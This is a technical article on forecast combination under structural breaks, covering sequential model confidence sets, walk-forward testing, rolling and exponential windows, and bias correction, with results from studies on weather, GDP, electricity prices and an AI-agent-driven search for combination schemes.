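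Differences in forecast accuracy are harder to detect when they come from short, extreme events. Suppose one loss difference out of T has an enormous value, D, and the others are negligible. The mean is D/T and the standard deviation is about D/√T, so the test statistic is about 1 however large D is, well below the usual threshold of 1.96. Iacone, Rossini and Viselli (2024), in *Comparing predictive ability in presence of instability over a very short time*, prove a version of this result. In their application to US GDP, the tests showed that professional forecasters beat a naive benchmark when the Covid-19 quarters were excluded, but not when they were included. They recommend excluding such periods from the pooled comparison and testing them separately. A forecaster concerned about drift should also report results for the excluded quarters, since a combination is most likely to fail in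 them.

### Monitoring many models at once

Someone who checks a test every week and stops at the first significant result will eventually get one by chance. *Sequential model confidence sets* offers a method for repeated checking that keeps a running list of the models that could still be the best and guarantees, at a chosen confidence level, that the list never omits the best one.

The guarantee rests on a betting argument. A hypothetical gambler starts with 1 unit and bets, forecast after forecast, against the claim that a given model is at least as good as its rivals. If the claim is true, the gambler can't expect to gain, and the chance of ever reaching 10 units is at most 10%. The method drops the model when the gambler reaches 10 units. This makes it cautious about dropping models. In a simulation with 49 forecasters and 1,000 dates, the list never lost the best forecaster, but it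 still held about eight on average at the end. The older, fixed-sample version of the method gave shorter lists but kept the best forecaster only about 80% of the time, below its nominal level of 90%.

The paper also applied the method to the German weather model that went through three major updates. At 166 stations from 2016 to 2023, it compared the raw wind-gust forecasts with eight statistical corrections, all of which predated the first update. When the results were averaged over all stations, two neural-network corrections stayed on the list throughout, and no method that dropped off came back.

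Results varied by station. At 56 stations the lists behaved much like the average. At 55 others, methods that had dropped out returned towards the end, and at the remaining 55 at least one method kept leaving and re-entering. A third neural-network method returned at many stations after the update of February 2021. At the lighthouse in Kiel, three methods were off the list for long periods but later became competitive again, so deleting them permanently in 2018 would have removed useful components. However, the lists rank methods by their average loss since the start, so a method can return long after its forecasts improve.

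### A walk-forward test

To find out whether a remedy would have worked, a forecaster replays the archive in date order:

1. On each past date, take only the component forecasts issued by then and the outcomes published by then.
2. Re-estimate the biases, the weights and any settings, such as a window length, from those data alone.
3. Issue the combined forecast, store it and move to the next date.
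4. Score the stored forecasts at the end.

The delay in step 1 is easy to get wrong. If forecasts are made h periods ahead and outcomes are published D periods after the event, the newest usable error belongs to the forecast issued h + D periods ago. For quarterly forecasts of growth a year ahead, with outcomes published one quarter late, that is five quarters. The error of the sixteenth forecast issued after a shift is therefore available 21 quarters after the shift.

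Kim, Byun and colleagues (2026), in *Downside-Controlled Online Forecast Combination under Delayed and Revised Outcomes*, measured how much the timing rule can matter by rerunning an existing method that adjusts a fixed forecasting model over time. On exchange-rate data, the method cut the MSE by 19.9% when it could learn from the early steps of a forecast before the later steps had happened, but by only 3.3% when it had to wait for the whole outcome. Learning from partial outcomes is legitimate if a forecaster has them in time, but methods tested under different timing rules are not comparable.

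Revisions also raise the question of which outcome to learn from. Kim and colleagues took the day-ahead electricity demand forecasts that grid operators publish for seven European zones and combined each with two corrected versions of itself. Operators report a provisional figure for actual demand within an hour and a settled one up to three months later. When the combination both learned from the provisional figures and was measured against them, it had a lower average MSE than the operators' forecasts in all seven zones. Measured against the settled figures, the same combined forecasts were better in only four. In Italy, where the two figures differed by 9.4% on average, the combination's MSE was 10.1% lower than the operator's on the provisional figures but 6.2% higher on the settled ones.

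The components had all learned from the same provisional figures, so they shared a bias relative to the settled ones that weights summing to one can't remove. Training on settled figures that arrived 30 days late restored the gain in every zone, with a 50% reduction in Italy. Kim and colleagues couldn't test the full three-month delay because their four years of data would have left too little to fit the corrections. In general, a forecaster should choose the outcome that users will judge the forecast by, and accept the longer wait if the revisions are large.

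Results for the weeks just after a break should be reported separately. In the earlier swap example, fitted weights had an MSE of 0.83 before the biases swapped and 3.5 afterwards, while equal weights had 1.5 throughout. Suppose the weights are out of date on 60 days of a 1,000-day test. The fitted weights then have an MSE of 0.99 over the whole test, which looks clearly better than equal weights, but on those 60 days their MSE is more than twice that of equal weights. The forecaster should take the break dates from the update log where possible, since picking them from the largest errors exaggerates the increase in MSE after a break.

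The remedy should also be compared with two benchmarks. Plain equal weights are the usual one, but Hendry and Clements warn against crediting weights with gains that come from bias correction. The second benchmark should therefore be equal weights with a bias term, estimated from the same data and under the same delays as the remedy.

### Searching many schemes on one archive

Each additional scheme a forecaster tries on the same archive raises the chance that one will look good by luck. Suppose 200 schemes are as accurate as equal weights, and chance moves each measured MSE by about 3%. If the chance errors are independent, the best of the 200 will look about 8% better than equal weights. Real schemes resemble one another, which makes the effect smaller, but a forecaster rarely knows by how much.

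AI coding agents make such searches easy. In *An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics*, Shin (2026) gave an agent, Claude Code, a single script to edit and a fixed program that scored each version. The task was to forecast euro area GDP growth from 23 participants in the European Central Bank's survey. Shin instructed the agent to find a rule for tuning one method, which discards most forecasters and pulls the weights of the rest towards equality. Three separate runs tried 661 versions in all, scored on 65 forecast dates up to 2016, and a log recorded each attempt. Shin assembled data for 2017 to 2025 only after the search, then scored the winners on them. The table gives root mean squared errors relative to the simple average, so a figure below 1 is an improvement.

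| Method | Search period | 2017–2025 | 2017–2025 without 2020 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best average of up to six forecasters (2019 study) | 0.954 | 0.974 | 0.932 |
| Run 1 | 0.858 | 0.945 | 0.861 |
| Run 2 | 0.510 | 0.811 | 0.739 |
| Run 2 without its bias correction | 0.869 | 0.990 | 0.976 |
| Run 3 | 0.808 | 1.089 | 1.165 |

All three winners performed much better in the search than on later data. Run 3 stayed closest to the assigned method and did worse than the simple average. Run 1 kept an advantage, though it picked some odd settings, such as weighting forecasters by the fourteenth power of their inverse recent error. Run 2 abandoned the assigned method. It ranks forecasters by recent accuracy, takes the median of the best ones and subtracts 80% of the latest error. The subtraction accounts for about 95% of its gain on the later data, which is why a bias-corrected benchmark matters.

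These later results are still weak evidence. They cover only 36 quarters, and the four quarters of 2020 account for about 87% of the simple average's total squared error. Run 2's improvement has a p-value of 0.127. When Shin rebuilt the data with a newer version of the GDP figures, Runs 1 and 2 kept their rankings, but Run 3 fell from 1.089 to 0.962. The training data for the agent's language model may also have included information about the later years.

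The test should also be checked for data that was unavailable when the forecasts were made. The scoring program gives each script the outcomes up to the previous target quarter. If the survey forecasts look a year ahead, the latest of those outcomes had not yet happened when the participants answered, and Run 2's correction would have used errors that nobody could have known. Shin also filled gaps in the later survey data by interpolating between a participant's answers before and after the gap, so the filled values depend on answers given later.

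Shin's safeguards also apply to a person trying schemes by hand. The person must keep the scoring code locked, log failures as well as successes, and use the later data for only one test. A forecaster who adjusts a scheme after seeing its score on those data has made them part of the search and needs new outcomes for the next test.

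## How much past data to learn from

A walk-forward test can compare many ways of using past errors, but it helps to know beforehand which are worth trying. A bias estimated from ten recent errors is noisy, while one estimated from five years of errors is steadier but may be out of date. Refitting on a rolling window and gradually reducing the weight on old errors are two ways to trade off noise and staleness, and a simple model of drift can be used to find the best balance.

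### The best window for a wandering bias

Suppose the bias follows a random walk, moving at each step by an independent random amount with mean zero and variance q. Each observed error is the current bias plus independent random error of variance σ². With σ = 1 and q = 0.01, the bias typically moves by 0.1 in one step and 1 in a hundred steps.

The forecaster estimates the current bias by the mean of the last m errors. This mean is off for two reasons. The random errors in it don't cancel completely, which leaves a variance of σ²/m. The bias has also moved since the older errors occurred. If it took a step k dates ago, every error from before that step misses it, and those errors make up a share 1 − k/m of the window. The step therefore adds q(1 − k/m)² to the variance of the estimate. Summed over the whole window, these terms come to about qm/3, so

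variance ≈ σ²/m + qm/3.

The total is smallest when the two parts are equal, at m = σ√(3/q). With σ = 1 and q = 0.01, the best window has about 17 errors and a variance of about 0.115. (The exact sum gives 0.111.)

A window half or twice the best length has a variance 25% higher, about 0.144, but this raises the MSE of the corrected forecast by less than 3%. The best length also changes slowly with the speed of drift, halving only when q quadruples. So a forecaster who knows only roughly how fast a bias moves can still choose a reasonable window.

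Late outcomes don't affect the best length in this model, but the bias keeps changing while the forecaster waits for them. Each period of delay adds q to the variance, so the five-quarter delay in the earlier example would add 0.05 here.

A forecaster can use different windows to estimate the weights and the bias. Suppose a forecaster refits a free regression with four weights and a constant, and only the constant drifts. Estimating five coefficients instead of one raises the noise to roughly 5σ²/m. The best window is then about 39 errors long, and the variance is 0.26, more than twice what it is when only the bias is estimated. It would be better to learn the weights from a long record and the bias from a short one.

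### Forgetting old errors gradually

In a rolling window, an error counts fully until the day it drops out. An exponentially weighted average reduces its influence a little at every step:

B(t) = (1 − α)B(t−1) + α·error(t).

Here B is the estimated bias and α is the forgetting factor, the weight given to the newest error. The error before that gets a weight of α(1 − α), the next α(1 − α)², and so on. The forecaster has to store only the latest value of B.

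The best α comes from the Kalman filter, a standard algorithm for tracking a moving quantity through noisy measurements. Let P be the variance of the estimate after the latest update. Before the next error arrives, the bias takes another step, so the variance of the old estimate grows to P + q. The next error is a fresh measurement of the bias with variance σ². Weighting the two in inverse proportion to their variances gives the new error a share of

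α = (P + q) / (P + q + σ²),

and the updated estimate has variance ασ². Once the filter has settled, this variance is the same at every step, so P = ασ². Substituting that into the formula for α gives α² = r(1 − α), where r = q/σ², and the solution is

α = (−r + √(r² + 4r)) / 2.

For r = 0.01, α is about 0.095 and the variance is also about 0.095, which is 14% less than the best window's exact 0.111. The gain comes from less staleness. An exponential average with α = 2/(m + 1) has exactly the same noise variance as a window of m errors, but it puts more weight on the newest ones. For a window of 17, the matching α is 0.111. Both have a noise variance of 0.059, but staleness adds 0.052 to the window's variance and only 0.038 to the exponential average's.

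In *Optimal Forecasts in the Presence of Structural Breaks*, Pesaran, Pick and Pranovich (2013) derived the weights on past observations that minimize the expected squared forecast error. For a mean that follows a random walk, these largely match the exponential weights. The match is poor when the record is short and α is close to zero, because the starting value still affects B. If B starts at zero, then after t errors it reflects only a share 1 − (1 − α)ᵗ of a constant bias, which is about 40% after ten errors with α = 0.05. Dividing B by this share removes the shortfall.

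### Recovery from a jump

Model updates shift the bias all at once, which neither rule assumes. After a jump and k new errors, the share of the jump still missing from the estimate is 1 − k/m for a rolling window of m errors, which falls to zero at k = m. For the exponential average, the missing share is (1 − α)ᵏ, which shrinks quickly at first but never reaches zero. The average absorbs half the jump in log 0.5 / log(1 − α) steps, its half-life, which is about 13.5 steps for α = 0.05 and about 7 for α = 0.095.

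A 39-error window average is as noisy as an exponential average with α = 0.05, but it takes 19.5 steps to absorb half of a jump of size δ in the bias. The exponential average stays closer to the new bias for about 31 steps, after which the window is closer. Summed over all forecasts after the jump, the remaining squared bias is 10.3δ² for the exponential average and 13.5δ² for the window.

A single unusually large error also shifts a window's mean twice. An error of 10 raises the mean of a 39-error window by 0.26 when it enters and lowers it by the same amount when it leaves 39 dates later, even though nothing has happened to the model.

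### Data from before the jump

Pesaran and Timmermann (2006), in *Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks*, showed that even when the forecaster knows the date of a jump, keeping some of the errors from before it can give better forecasts than discarding them all. The old errors introduce bias, but they also reduce the noise.

Suppose the bias jumped ten errors ago by half a standard deviation of the random error. The mean of the ten new errors has a variance of 0.1, in units of the random error's variance. Extending the window to 12 or 13 errors, which includes two or three from before the jump, lowers the expected squared error of the bias estimate to 0.09. If the jump was one standard deviation instead, the best window is 10.5 errors, so the old errors are almost useless. If the jump was half a standard deviation but only two errors have followed it, the best window is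 the entire record, because two errors are too few to estimate the new bias well.

Pesaran and colleagues showed that the best way to use the old errors is to give every error from before the jump one weight and every error after it a larger one, rather than weighting all errors in a window equally. With 90 old errors, ten new ones and a jump of 0.5, the old errors together should get 28% of the weight and the new ones 72%. These are the inverse-MSE weights of Bates and Granger, applied to two estimates of the same bias. The mean of the old errors has an MSE of 0.25 + 0.01, and the mean of the new errors has an MSE of 0.1.

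The table gives the expected squared error of the estimated bias, in units of σ², for a record of 100 errors in which the bias may have jumped ten errors ago.

| Rule | No jump | Jump of 0.5 | Jump of 1 | Jump of 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All 100 errors | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.82 | 3.25 |
| Last 10 errors | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Best mix, if date and size are known | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
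| Last 17 errors | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.74 |
| Exponential, α = 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.11 | 0.38 | 1.45 |
| Exponential, α = 0.095 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.19 | 0.59 |
| Average over all windows from 5 to 100 | 0.02 | 0.14 | 0.51 | 1.99 |

Knowing when a bias jumped helps far more than any fixed forgetting rule if the jump is 2, but it helps very little if the jump is 0.5. For the smaller jump, an exponential average with α = 0.095 does better than averaging only the ten errors since the jump.

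Forecasters usually have to estimate the date of a break from the errors themselves, and small jumps are hard to date. Pesaran and colleagues therefore also derived weights that average over all possible break dates. When they forecast economic growth from interest rates in nine industrial countries for 1994 to 2009, these weights gave the largest improvement over equal weights, and methods that relied on estimated break dates did poorly. When a model is updated, the forecaster knows the date and may also have version records and reforecasts. *Finite sample forecast properties and window length under breaks in cointegrated systems* also found that data from before a break can help when forecasting series that wander but stay tied to each other in the long run.

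### Averaging over several windows

A forecaster who can't choose a window can compute the forecast with several and average the results. *Forecast Combination Across Estimation Windows* (Pesaran and Pick, 2011) shows that, after a jump, the average always has less bias than the forecast from the longest window in it. Its variance can be higher, so it does slightly worse when the jump is tiny or absent. In the table above, averaging is 0.008 worse than using all the errors if there was no jump, and 0.31 better after a jump of 1.

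Averaging over windows also discounts old data, because the newest errors are in every window and the oldest are only in the longest. It discounts gently, so it recovers from a large jump more slowly than either exponential average in the table.

Pesaran and Pick also compared it with using a statistical test to date the break and then forecasting from only the data after the break. In simulations with 100 observations and a noise variance of 1, the test-based forecasts had an MSE 0.11 to 0.16 higher for jumps of up to 0.75 standard deviations. For jumps of one standard deviation, their MSE was 0.01 to 0.24 lower.

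The evidence from real data is less decisive. For weekly returns on 20 stock index futures, averaging ten windows within the latest three years gave a root mean squared error about 3% lower than the test-based forecasts did. But a single window of 85 weeks did as well, and the full three-year window was only 0.4% worse. Weekly returns are so hard to predict that most rules that use a fairly long stretch of past data perform alike.

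### Choosing the memory from past errors

The formulas depend on q and σ², which are unknown. Estimating q directly is hard when the drift is slow. The difference between two errors k steps apart has variance 2σ² + kq, so with σ² = 1 and q = 0.01, one step adds only 0.01 to a variance of 2, and even 100 steps raise it only to 3.

Giraitis, Kapetanios and Price (2013), in *Adaptive forecasting in the presence of recent and ongoing structural change*, run walk-forward tests of each candidate window or forgetting factor and keep the one with the smallest average squared error. They prove that in long records this does almost as well as knowing the best setting in advance, whether the mean is constant, wanders, follows a trend or jumps. The method also performed well on 97 US macroeconomic series.

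This method adapts slowly to a recent jump because most of the past dates it scores lie before the jump, when a long memory worked best. With independent random errors, a rolling window chosen in this way switches to the data after the jump only after about (σ/δ)√(3T) dates, where σ is the standard deviation of the errors, δ is the size of the jump and T is the length of the record. For a jump of one standard deviation, that is about 24 dates in a record of 200 and 55 in a record of 1,000, so a longer record makes the method slower to adapt. In a simulation with 200 observations and a jump of this size 40 dates before the end, the chosen window had an MSE 31% below that of the full-sample mean, and the chosen exponential average had one 35% below. Using only the data since the jump would have lowered the MSE by 39%. Giraitis and colleagues suggest also letting the method choose how far back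 to score the candidates, which shortens this delay.

When random errors are correlated, yesterday's error helps to predict the random part of today's error as well as the bias. Giraitis and colleagues show that if the correlation between successive random errors is above 1/3, exponential weights should have a short memory even when the bias never moves. In their simulations with a correlation of 0.7, the exponential average had a 33% lower MSE than the full-sample mean, while a rolling window brought no gain. The errors of the averaged airline forecasts have a correlation of 0.54, which is above the threshold. The winning rule in Shin's second run, which subtracted 80% of the latest error, is an extreme case of short memory.

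This only works if the latest error arrives in time. With a correlation of 0.54 that decays geometrically, an error is almost useless for predicting another five periods later (0.54⁵ is about 0.05). At that delay, the main effect of the correlation is to add noise to any average, which lengthens the best window in the running example from 17 errors to about 32. The same correlation can therefore make either a shorter or a longer memory better, depending on the delay.

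### The same season from earlier years

The most recent errors are not always the most relevant. Suppose a temperature model runs 2 degrees too warm in midsummer and 2 degrees too cold in midwinter, varying smoothly in between, with independent daily random errors of variance 1. Averaging the last 40 days of errors gives roughly the bias of 20 days ago. In spring and autumn, when the bias changes fastest, this estimate is off by about 0.7 degrees. Over the year, the squared error from this lag averages about 0.25, ten times the 0.025 variance that random errors add to the estimate. The best window for a simple average is about 15 days, with an expected squared error of about 0.10.

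If the cycle repeats, the forecaster can instead take the 81 days centred on today's date in each of the last four years. The days before and after the date offset each other, so the lag disappears, and 324 errors leave little noise. The expected squared error falls to about 0.015. But most of the data are more than a year old, so a model update could make them misleading.

Lang, Lerch and colleagues (2020), in *Remember the past*, tested this trade-off on real forecasts. They corrected ECMWF temperature forecasts for 15 sites in Germany, Austria and Switzerland, at lead times of 12 to 72 hours. The forecasts came as sets of 50 runs of one model from slightly different starting conditions. The correction predicted the mean of the temperature distribution from the average of the runs and its spread from the spread of the runs, which takes four coefficients per site and lead time. The paper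 compared four ways to estimate them:

- a rolling window of the latest 40 days
- the same window, with the coefficients allowed to move only slightly from one day to the next
- the latest 40 days plus the 81 days around the same date in earlier years, up to four years back
- one model fitted to four years of data, with coefficients that vary smoothly over the year

On 8 March 2016 ECMWF made its model's grid finer, which changed the model's terrain heights and so probably its temperature bias. Lang and colleagues set up three tests around that date. The first used only data from before the change. In the second, the methods were trained on data from the old version and scored on the two years right after the change, though the rolling schemes took in new data as they went. The third included the change in the training data. They scored the forecasts with the continuous ranked probability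 score, which measures how far a forecast distribution lies from the outcome.

The two schemes that used several years of data were about 3 to 5% better in the median than the plain 40-day window. They kept most of this advantage across the model change at sites in the plains and the Alpine foreland. At the mountain sites, the advantage vanished in the two years after the change, then returned in the last test, where the training data included both model versions. The plain window's coefficients varied strongly from week to week. Limiting how much they could change each day helped only a little in the lowlands and made the forecasts worse in the mountains. Lang and colleagues repeated the comparison for daily rainfall with an 80-day window and found a similar ranking.

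How far this applies to other updates depends on the size of the jump. In *Revision of 'npg-2019-49'*, a reply to the paper's reviewers, Lang (2019) reports that model height at Altdorf, the most affected site, changed by 47.4 metres. Air cools by roughly 6.5°C per kilometre, so this corresponds to a temperature difference of about 0.3°C. The coefficients at Altdorf moved no more in the first 40 days after the change than in the rest of the year.

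The old data would make the forecasts worse, reversing the result, if the jump exceeded about a quarter of σ, or 0.5°C if σ is 2°C. This rough calculation is for 40 days after an update, when the scheme with extra years has 40 new errors and 324 old ones, so it still carries 89% of the old bias. The plain window has only new errors, but estimating two coefficients for the mean from 40 days adds noise of about 0.05σ². The calculation ignores the seasonal lag, which makes the plain window less accurate and so raises the threshold. The change at Altdorf was below the threshold, but the 2°F (1.1°C) shift that the US weather service found in 2001 was well above it.

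The test after the change also ran for two years. The first 40 days made up only about 5% of it, so a large loss in those weeks could have gone unnoticed. Lang and colleagues warn that other updates may behave differently. *Operational convection-permitting COSMO/ICON ensemble predictions at observation sites (CIENS)* (2025), which describes a long archive of operational forecasts, still lists adapting corrections to ongoing model changes as a challenge for weather services.

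### Window lengths in electricity markets

Researchers who forecast electricity prices refit their models every day and have tested window lengths extensively, but they have not agreed on the best one. *Regularization for electricity price forecasting* (2024) used 728 days after limited tests against three shorter windows, and called the best length a subject of lively discussion. *Day-Ahead Electricity Price Forecasting Using Merit-Order Curves Time Series* (2025) used 364 days, citing earlier evidence that about a year is the best single window.

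Averaging forecasts from models fitted on different lengths of past data avoids having to choose one length. *Probabilistic forecasting with a hybrid Factor-QRA approach* (2023) fitted the same price model on every window from 56 to 728 days, which gave 673 forecasts for each hour, and cites evidence that pooling such a set can beat any single window.

Averaging forecasts from a few calibration windows can be enough. Serafin and Nitka (2025), in *Data-driven Calibration Sample Selection and Forecast Combination in Electricity Price Forecasting*, forecast next-day prices in Germany, Spain and New England from 2021 to 2024, a period that includes the energy crisis. They averaged the forecasts from three short windows (56, 84 and 112 days) and three long ones (714, 721 and 728 days). The table shows the change in root mean squared error from using the 728-day window alone.

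| Market | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Germany | −16% | −13% | −18% | −5% |
| Spain | −5% | −6% | −11% | −12% |
| New England | −3% | −4% | −10% | +3% |

The average did worse than the single window only in New England in 2024, and even there the average over all 673 windows did better. Short windows adapt to new price levels, while long ones limit noise. Each window is used to train a whole price model, so the gains reflect changes in all its coefficients and may be smaller when only a bias term is estimated.

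Serafin and Nitka also tried choosing past days by similarity instead of age. For each hour to be forecast, their method finds the past days with the most similar recent prices, expected demand net of wind and solar power, and fuel costs, and fits the model only to those days. It does this with the numbers of days that would have worked best on recent dates, then averages the resulting forecasts. This beat the six-window average in 11 of the 12 cases, by 2 to 13%. A simpler version, which always used the 182 most similar days out of 728, beat the full 728-day window in all 12 cases and the six-window average in every case except Spain in 2022 and 2023.

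The best number of similar days to learn from was 100 or fewer in volatile periods and between 200 and 300 when prices were lower, so a number fixed in a calm year would have been too large in the crisis. In a simulation of battery trading, the most accurate method often earned less than methods with larger errors.

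## Removing bias with an explicit term

A forecaster who has estimated a bias can subtract it from each component before averaging, include it as the constant in the combining regression, or subtract it from the combined forecast. Weather forecasters generally correct each component separately, according to *MOS temperature and dewpoint forecasts*, a US weather service note. The system Stensrud describes in *Postprocessing multimodel ensemble data* subtracts a running mean of past errors from each model's forecast and can start delivering corrected forecasts within a few weeks of the first raw ones.

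### Before or after averaging

If the weights are fixed and sum to one, correcting before averaging and correcting after it give the same forecast. Suppose the forecaster estimates every model's bias Bᵢ with the same rule, such as the mean of the last 20 errors or an exponentially weighted average. Then

w₁(f₁ − B₁) + w₂(f₂ − B₂) = (w₁f₁ + w₂f₂) − (w₁B₁ + w₂B₂).

The last bracket is a weighted average of the two models' average past errors. It equals the average past error of the combined forecast, which the forecaster would subtract after combining, because the order of averaging does not matter. If two equally weighted models have run 3 and 1 too high, the forecaster gets the same result by subtracting 3 and 1 before combining or 2 afterwards. A regression constant fitted to the same errors makes the same correction, as the section on fixed weights showed.

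Correcting each model's bias separately gives different results from correcting the average when the rule for estimating bias differs between models. A forecaster may want to use a long history for a stable model and a short one for a model that changes often, or to restart the estimate for one model after an update. This requires a separate bias term for each model. Separate terms also help when models drop in and out, because the bias of the average then depends on which models are available.

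Changing the weights can also make the combined forecast's average past error differ from its current bias. Suppose two models have biases of 2 and 0, and the weights move from ½ each to ¼ and ¾. The combined forecast's past errors average 1, but its bias is now 0.5, so a correction term based on those errors overcorrects by 0.5. The forecaster can avoid this by recomputing the past combined errors with the current weights.

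The order of bias correction and pooling also matters if the pool is a median. Suppose three models have independent random errors of variance 1 and biases of −6, 0 and +6. The median of the raw forecasts is almost always the unbiased model's forecast, so its MSE is about 1. This median has no bias, so subtracting a bias term from it does nothing. If the forecaster corrects each model first, the median draws on all three and its MSE is 0.45. The simple average has an MSE of 0.33 with either order.

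### Weights for corrected forecasts

A forecaster who corrects the components should compute the weights from the corrected errors. Weights from raw errors penalise a model for bias that the correction has already removed. In the running example, with biases of 0 and 2, raw errors lead to weights of 5/6 and 1/6. After the correction both models are equally accurate, and these weights give a combined MSE of 0.72, compared with 0.5 for equal weights.

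Each bias should be estimated only from earlier data, so that the corrected errors are the ones the forecaster would have made at the time. Subtracting a window's mean error from the errors in that same window makes the corrected errors too small. With m independent errors, their variance is σ²(1 − 1/m), while the next corrected forecast has an MSE of σ²(1 + 1/m). A model corrected with 10 errors then appears better than an equally good one corrected with 100 (0.90σ² against 0.99σ²), although its forecasts are worse (1.10σ² against 1.01σ²). The effect on the weights is small in this case, but it favours the model with the worse forecasts.

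### When a correction pays

A bias estimate is itself uncertain, so subtracting it can do harm. Suppose the bias b is constant and the forecaster subtracts the mean of the last n errors, which are independent with variance σ². The uncorrected forecast has an MSE of b² + σ². The corrected forecast has no bias, but it takes on the random error of the estimate, so its MSE is σ² + σ²/n. Correction therefore helps only if

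b² > σ²/n.

Correcting a bias is worthwhile only if the bias is larger than one standard error of its estimate. For a temperature model whose random errors have a standard deviation of 2°C, the bias must exceed 0.5°C if the correction is based on 16 errors, and 2°C if it is based on a single error.

When the bias drifts, the variance of the bias estimate, including the error from using old data, replaces σ²/n. In the earlier random-walk example, the estimate from the best window had a variance of about 0.115, so correction helps when the bias exceeds about a third of σ.

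The rule applies to the forecast that people will use, and checking each component separately can give the wrong answer. Suppose ten models all run 0.2σ too high and have independent random errors, with 16 recorded errors each. For any one of them, b² is 0.04σ², which is below σ²/n at 0.0625σ², so correcting it would make it less accurate. The equally weighted average has the same bias but only a tenth of the variance, so the threshold falls to 0.00625σ² and the average is well worth correcting. The opposite can happen when the biases have different signs. Two equally weighted models with biases of +σ and −σ each need correcting if used alone, but their average doesn't because the biases cancel.

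The bias b is unknown, and the squared mean error overstates b² by σ²/n on average. A forecaster might therefore correct only when the squared mean error exceeds 2σ²/n, which means the mean error is more than about 1.4 standard errors from zero. If there is no bias, this rule reduces the expected squared error added by correction from σ²/n to 0.57σ²/n. But if the bias is 1.5 standard errors, the rule leaves it uncorrected nearly half the time. The expected squared error is then 1.56σ²/n higher than if b were known, whereas always correcting would add only σ²/n.

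Subtracting only part of the estimated bias can give a lower MSE than subtracting all or none of it. The best share to subtract is b²/(b² + σ²/n), where b is the bias and σ²/n is the variance of its estimate. This share is close to one when the bias is large and one half when the bias equals one standard error. In the second case, subtracting half the estimate adds 0.5σ²/n to the MSE, while subtracting all or none of it adds σ²/n.

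### Intercept correction

Economists who forecast with large models have long adjusted the results by hand, often by adding back the model's latest error. They call this intercept correction because it amounts to changing the constant in an equation. Clements and Hendry (1996) showed in *Intercept Corrections and Structural Change* that if a constant in the economy shifts before the forecast, the model's latest error contains the whole shift plus one period's random error. Adding that error back at every step of the forecast removes the bias completely if only the constant has changed.

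Correcting a forecast by its latest error also adds the random part of that error. One step ahead, the corrected forecast's error is the difference between two independent random errors, so its variance is 2σ². Further ahead, the variance is more than double that of the uncorrected forecast. The b² > σ²/n rule applies with n = 1, so one step ahead the correction helps only if the shift is larger than σ. Clements and Hendry note that averaging several recent errors gives a more precise estimate of the shift, as long as the break happened long enough ago.

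They tested this on British wages, prices and unemployment with a model that pulls the three back towards a long-run relationship. They estimated it on data up to 1979 and used it to make forecasts until early 1993, looking up to 12 quarters ahead. The relationship seems to have shifted in the 1980s, and the model's earnings forecasts ran too high. The table gives the bias of those forecasts and the standard deviation of their errors, both in per cent.

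| Quarters ahead | Uncorrected: bias, s.d. | Latest error added back: bias, s.d. | Mean of latest four errors added back: bias, s.d. |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.9, 1.4 | 0.1, 1.2 | 0.2, 1.1 |
| 4 | 3.6, 3.8 | 0.9, 4.4 | 1.3, 2.9 |
| 8 | 6.8, 4.4 | 2.5, 8.4 | 3.0, 4.9 |
| 12 | 8.9, 3.7 | 3.2, 12.2 | 4.1, 8.0 |

For forecasts 12 quarters ahead, adding back the latest error cut the bias by almost two thirds but more than tripled the standard deviation, so the root mean squared error (RMSE) rose from 9.6 to 12.6%. Using the last four errors instead lowered the RMSE from 9.6 to 9.0%. For forecasts four quarters ahead, it lowered the RMSE from 5.2 to 3.2%.

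Clements and Hendry also tried adding the error back at the first step only. This barely changed the variance but left a bias of 8.7% at 12 quarters. Without any correction, a simpler model of quarterly changes, which had no long-run relationship that could become outdated, did about as well at four quarters and better at 12, where its RMSE was 7.5%. A forecaster who expects breaks may therefore gain as much from including a component like this as from correcting one that adapts slowly.

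### Correcting the average of a survey

In a survey, many participants have records too short for separate corrections. Capistrán and Timmermann proposed correcting the average instead, by regressing past outcomes on a constant and the equally weighted survey forecast:

y = α + β × average forecast + random error.

Regressing the outcome on the average forecast takes two coefficients, an intercept α and a slope β, however many people answer, and the same people don't have to answer every time. It has worked well in practice. But an α estimated from a long record goes out of date like any fixed constant, and a β other than one can create a new bias when the level of the outcome changes. Setting β to one and estimating α from recent errors reduces the regression to a simple bias term.

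Aiolfi, Capistrán and Timmermann (2010), in *Forecast Combinations*, extend this regression with recent values of the outcome and a few factors that summarise over a hundred other economic series, to remove any part of the error that this information could have predicted. Each addition means another coefficient to estimate, and the uncorrected average already forecasts well. Across 14 US variables at four horizons, it beat all of their time-series models in 36 of 56 cases.

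The weights can also account for the predictable part of the error. Gibbs and Vasnev (2024), in *Conditionally optimal weights and forward-looking approaches to combining forecasts*, choose the weights that minimise the expected MSE for the coming period, given what is known now. In the earlier notation, the matrix S = Σ + bb′ then contains the biases predicted for that period, whereas ordinary weights reflect average past biases. If the forecaster expects model 2's forecast to be 2 units too high next quarter, the best weights in the running example are 5/6 and 1/6. If the forecaster expects no bias the quarter after, the weights return to one half each. In real-time tests, Gibbs and Vasnev found significant gains for inflation and other US economic series.

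When the biases are predicted accurately, subtracting them still works better than reweighting, as in the earlier example. Reweighting is safer when the predictions are poor, because positive weights keep the combined forecast between the highest and lowest component forecasts. Negative weights remove that protection. Radchenko, Vasnev and Wang (2023) point out that weights turn negative when several forecasts are expected to miss on the same side, and that small estimation errors can then change the weights a great deal.

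### Subtracting part of the last error

A much simpler method is to subtract a fraction γ of the combined forecast's last error from its next forecast. Averaging had cut the MSE of the airline forecasts by 20%, from 188 for the better forecast to 150. Liu and Vasnev show that subtracting half of the previous month's error from each averaged forecast would have cut it by another 31%, to 103.

Most of the gain comes from tracking the errors as they change. The average forecast was only 3.5 too high over the year, and subtracting that amount with hindsight would have lowered the MSE to 138. The correction helped in nine of the 12 months. It did the most harm in May, when it adjusted for half of April's large error and turned a forecast that was 3 too high into one that was 13 too high.

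A short calculation shows when the method works. Suppose the errors average zero, have a constant variance and have a correlation of ρ from one period to the next. The corrected forecast's MSE, relative to the uncorrected one, is then

1 + γ² − 2γρ.

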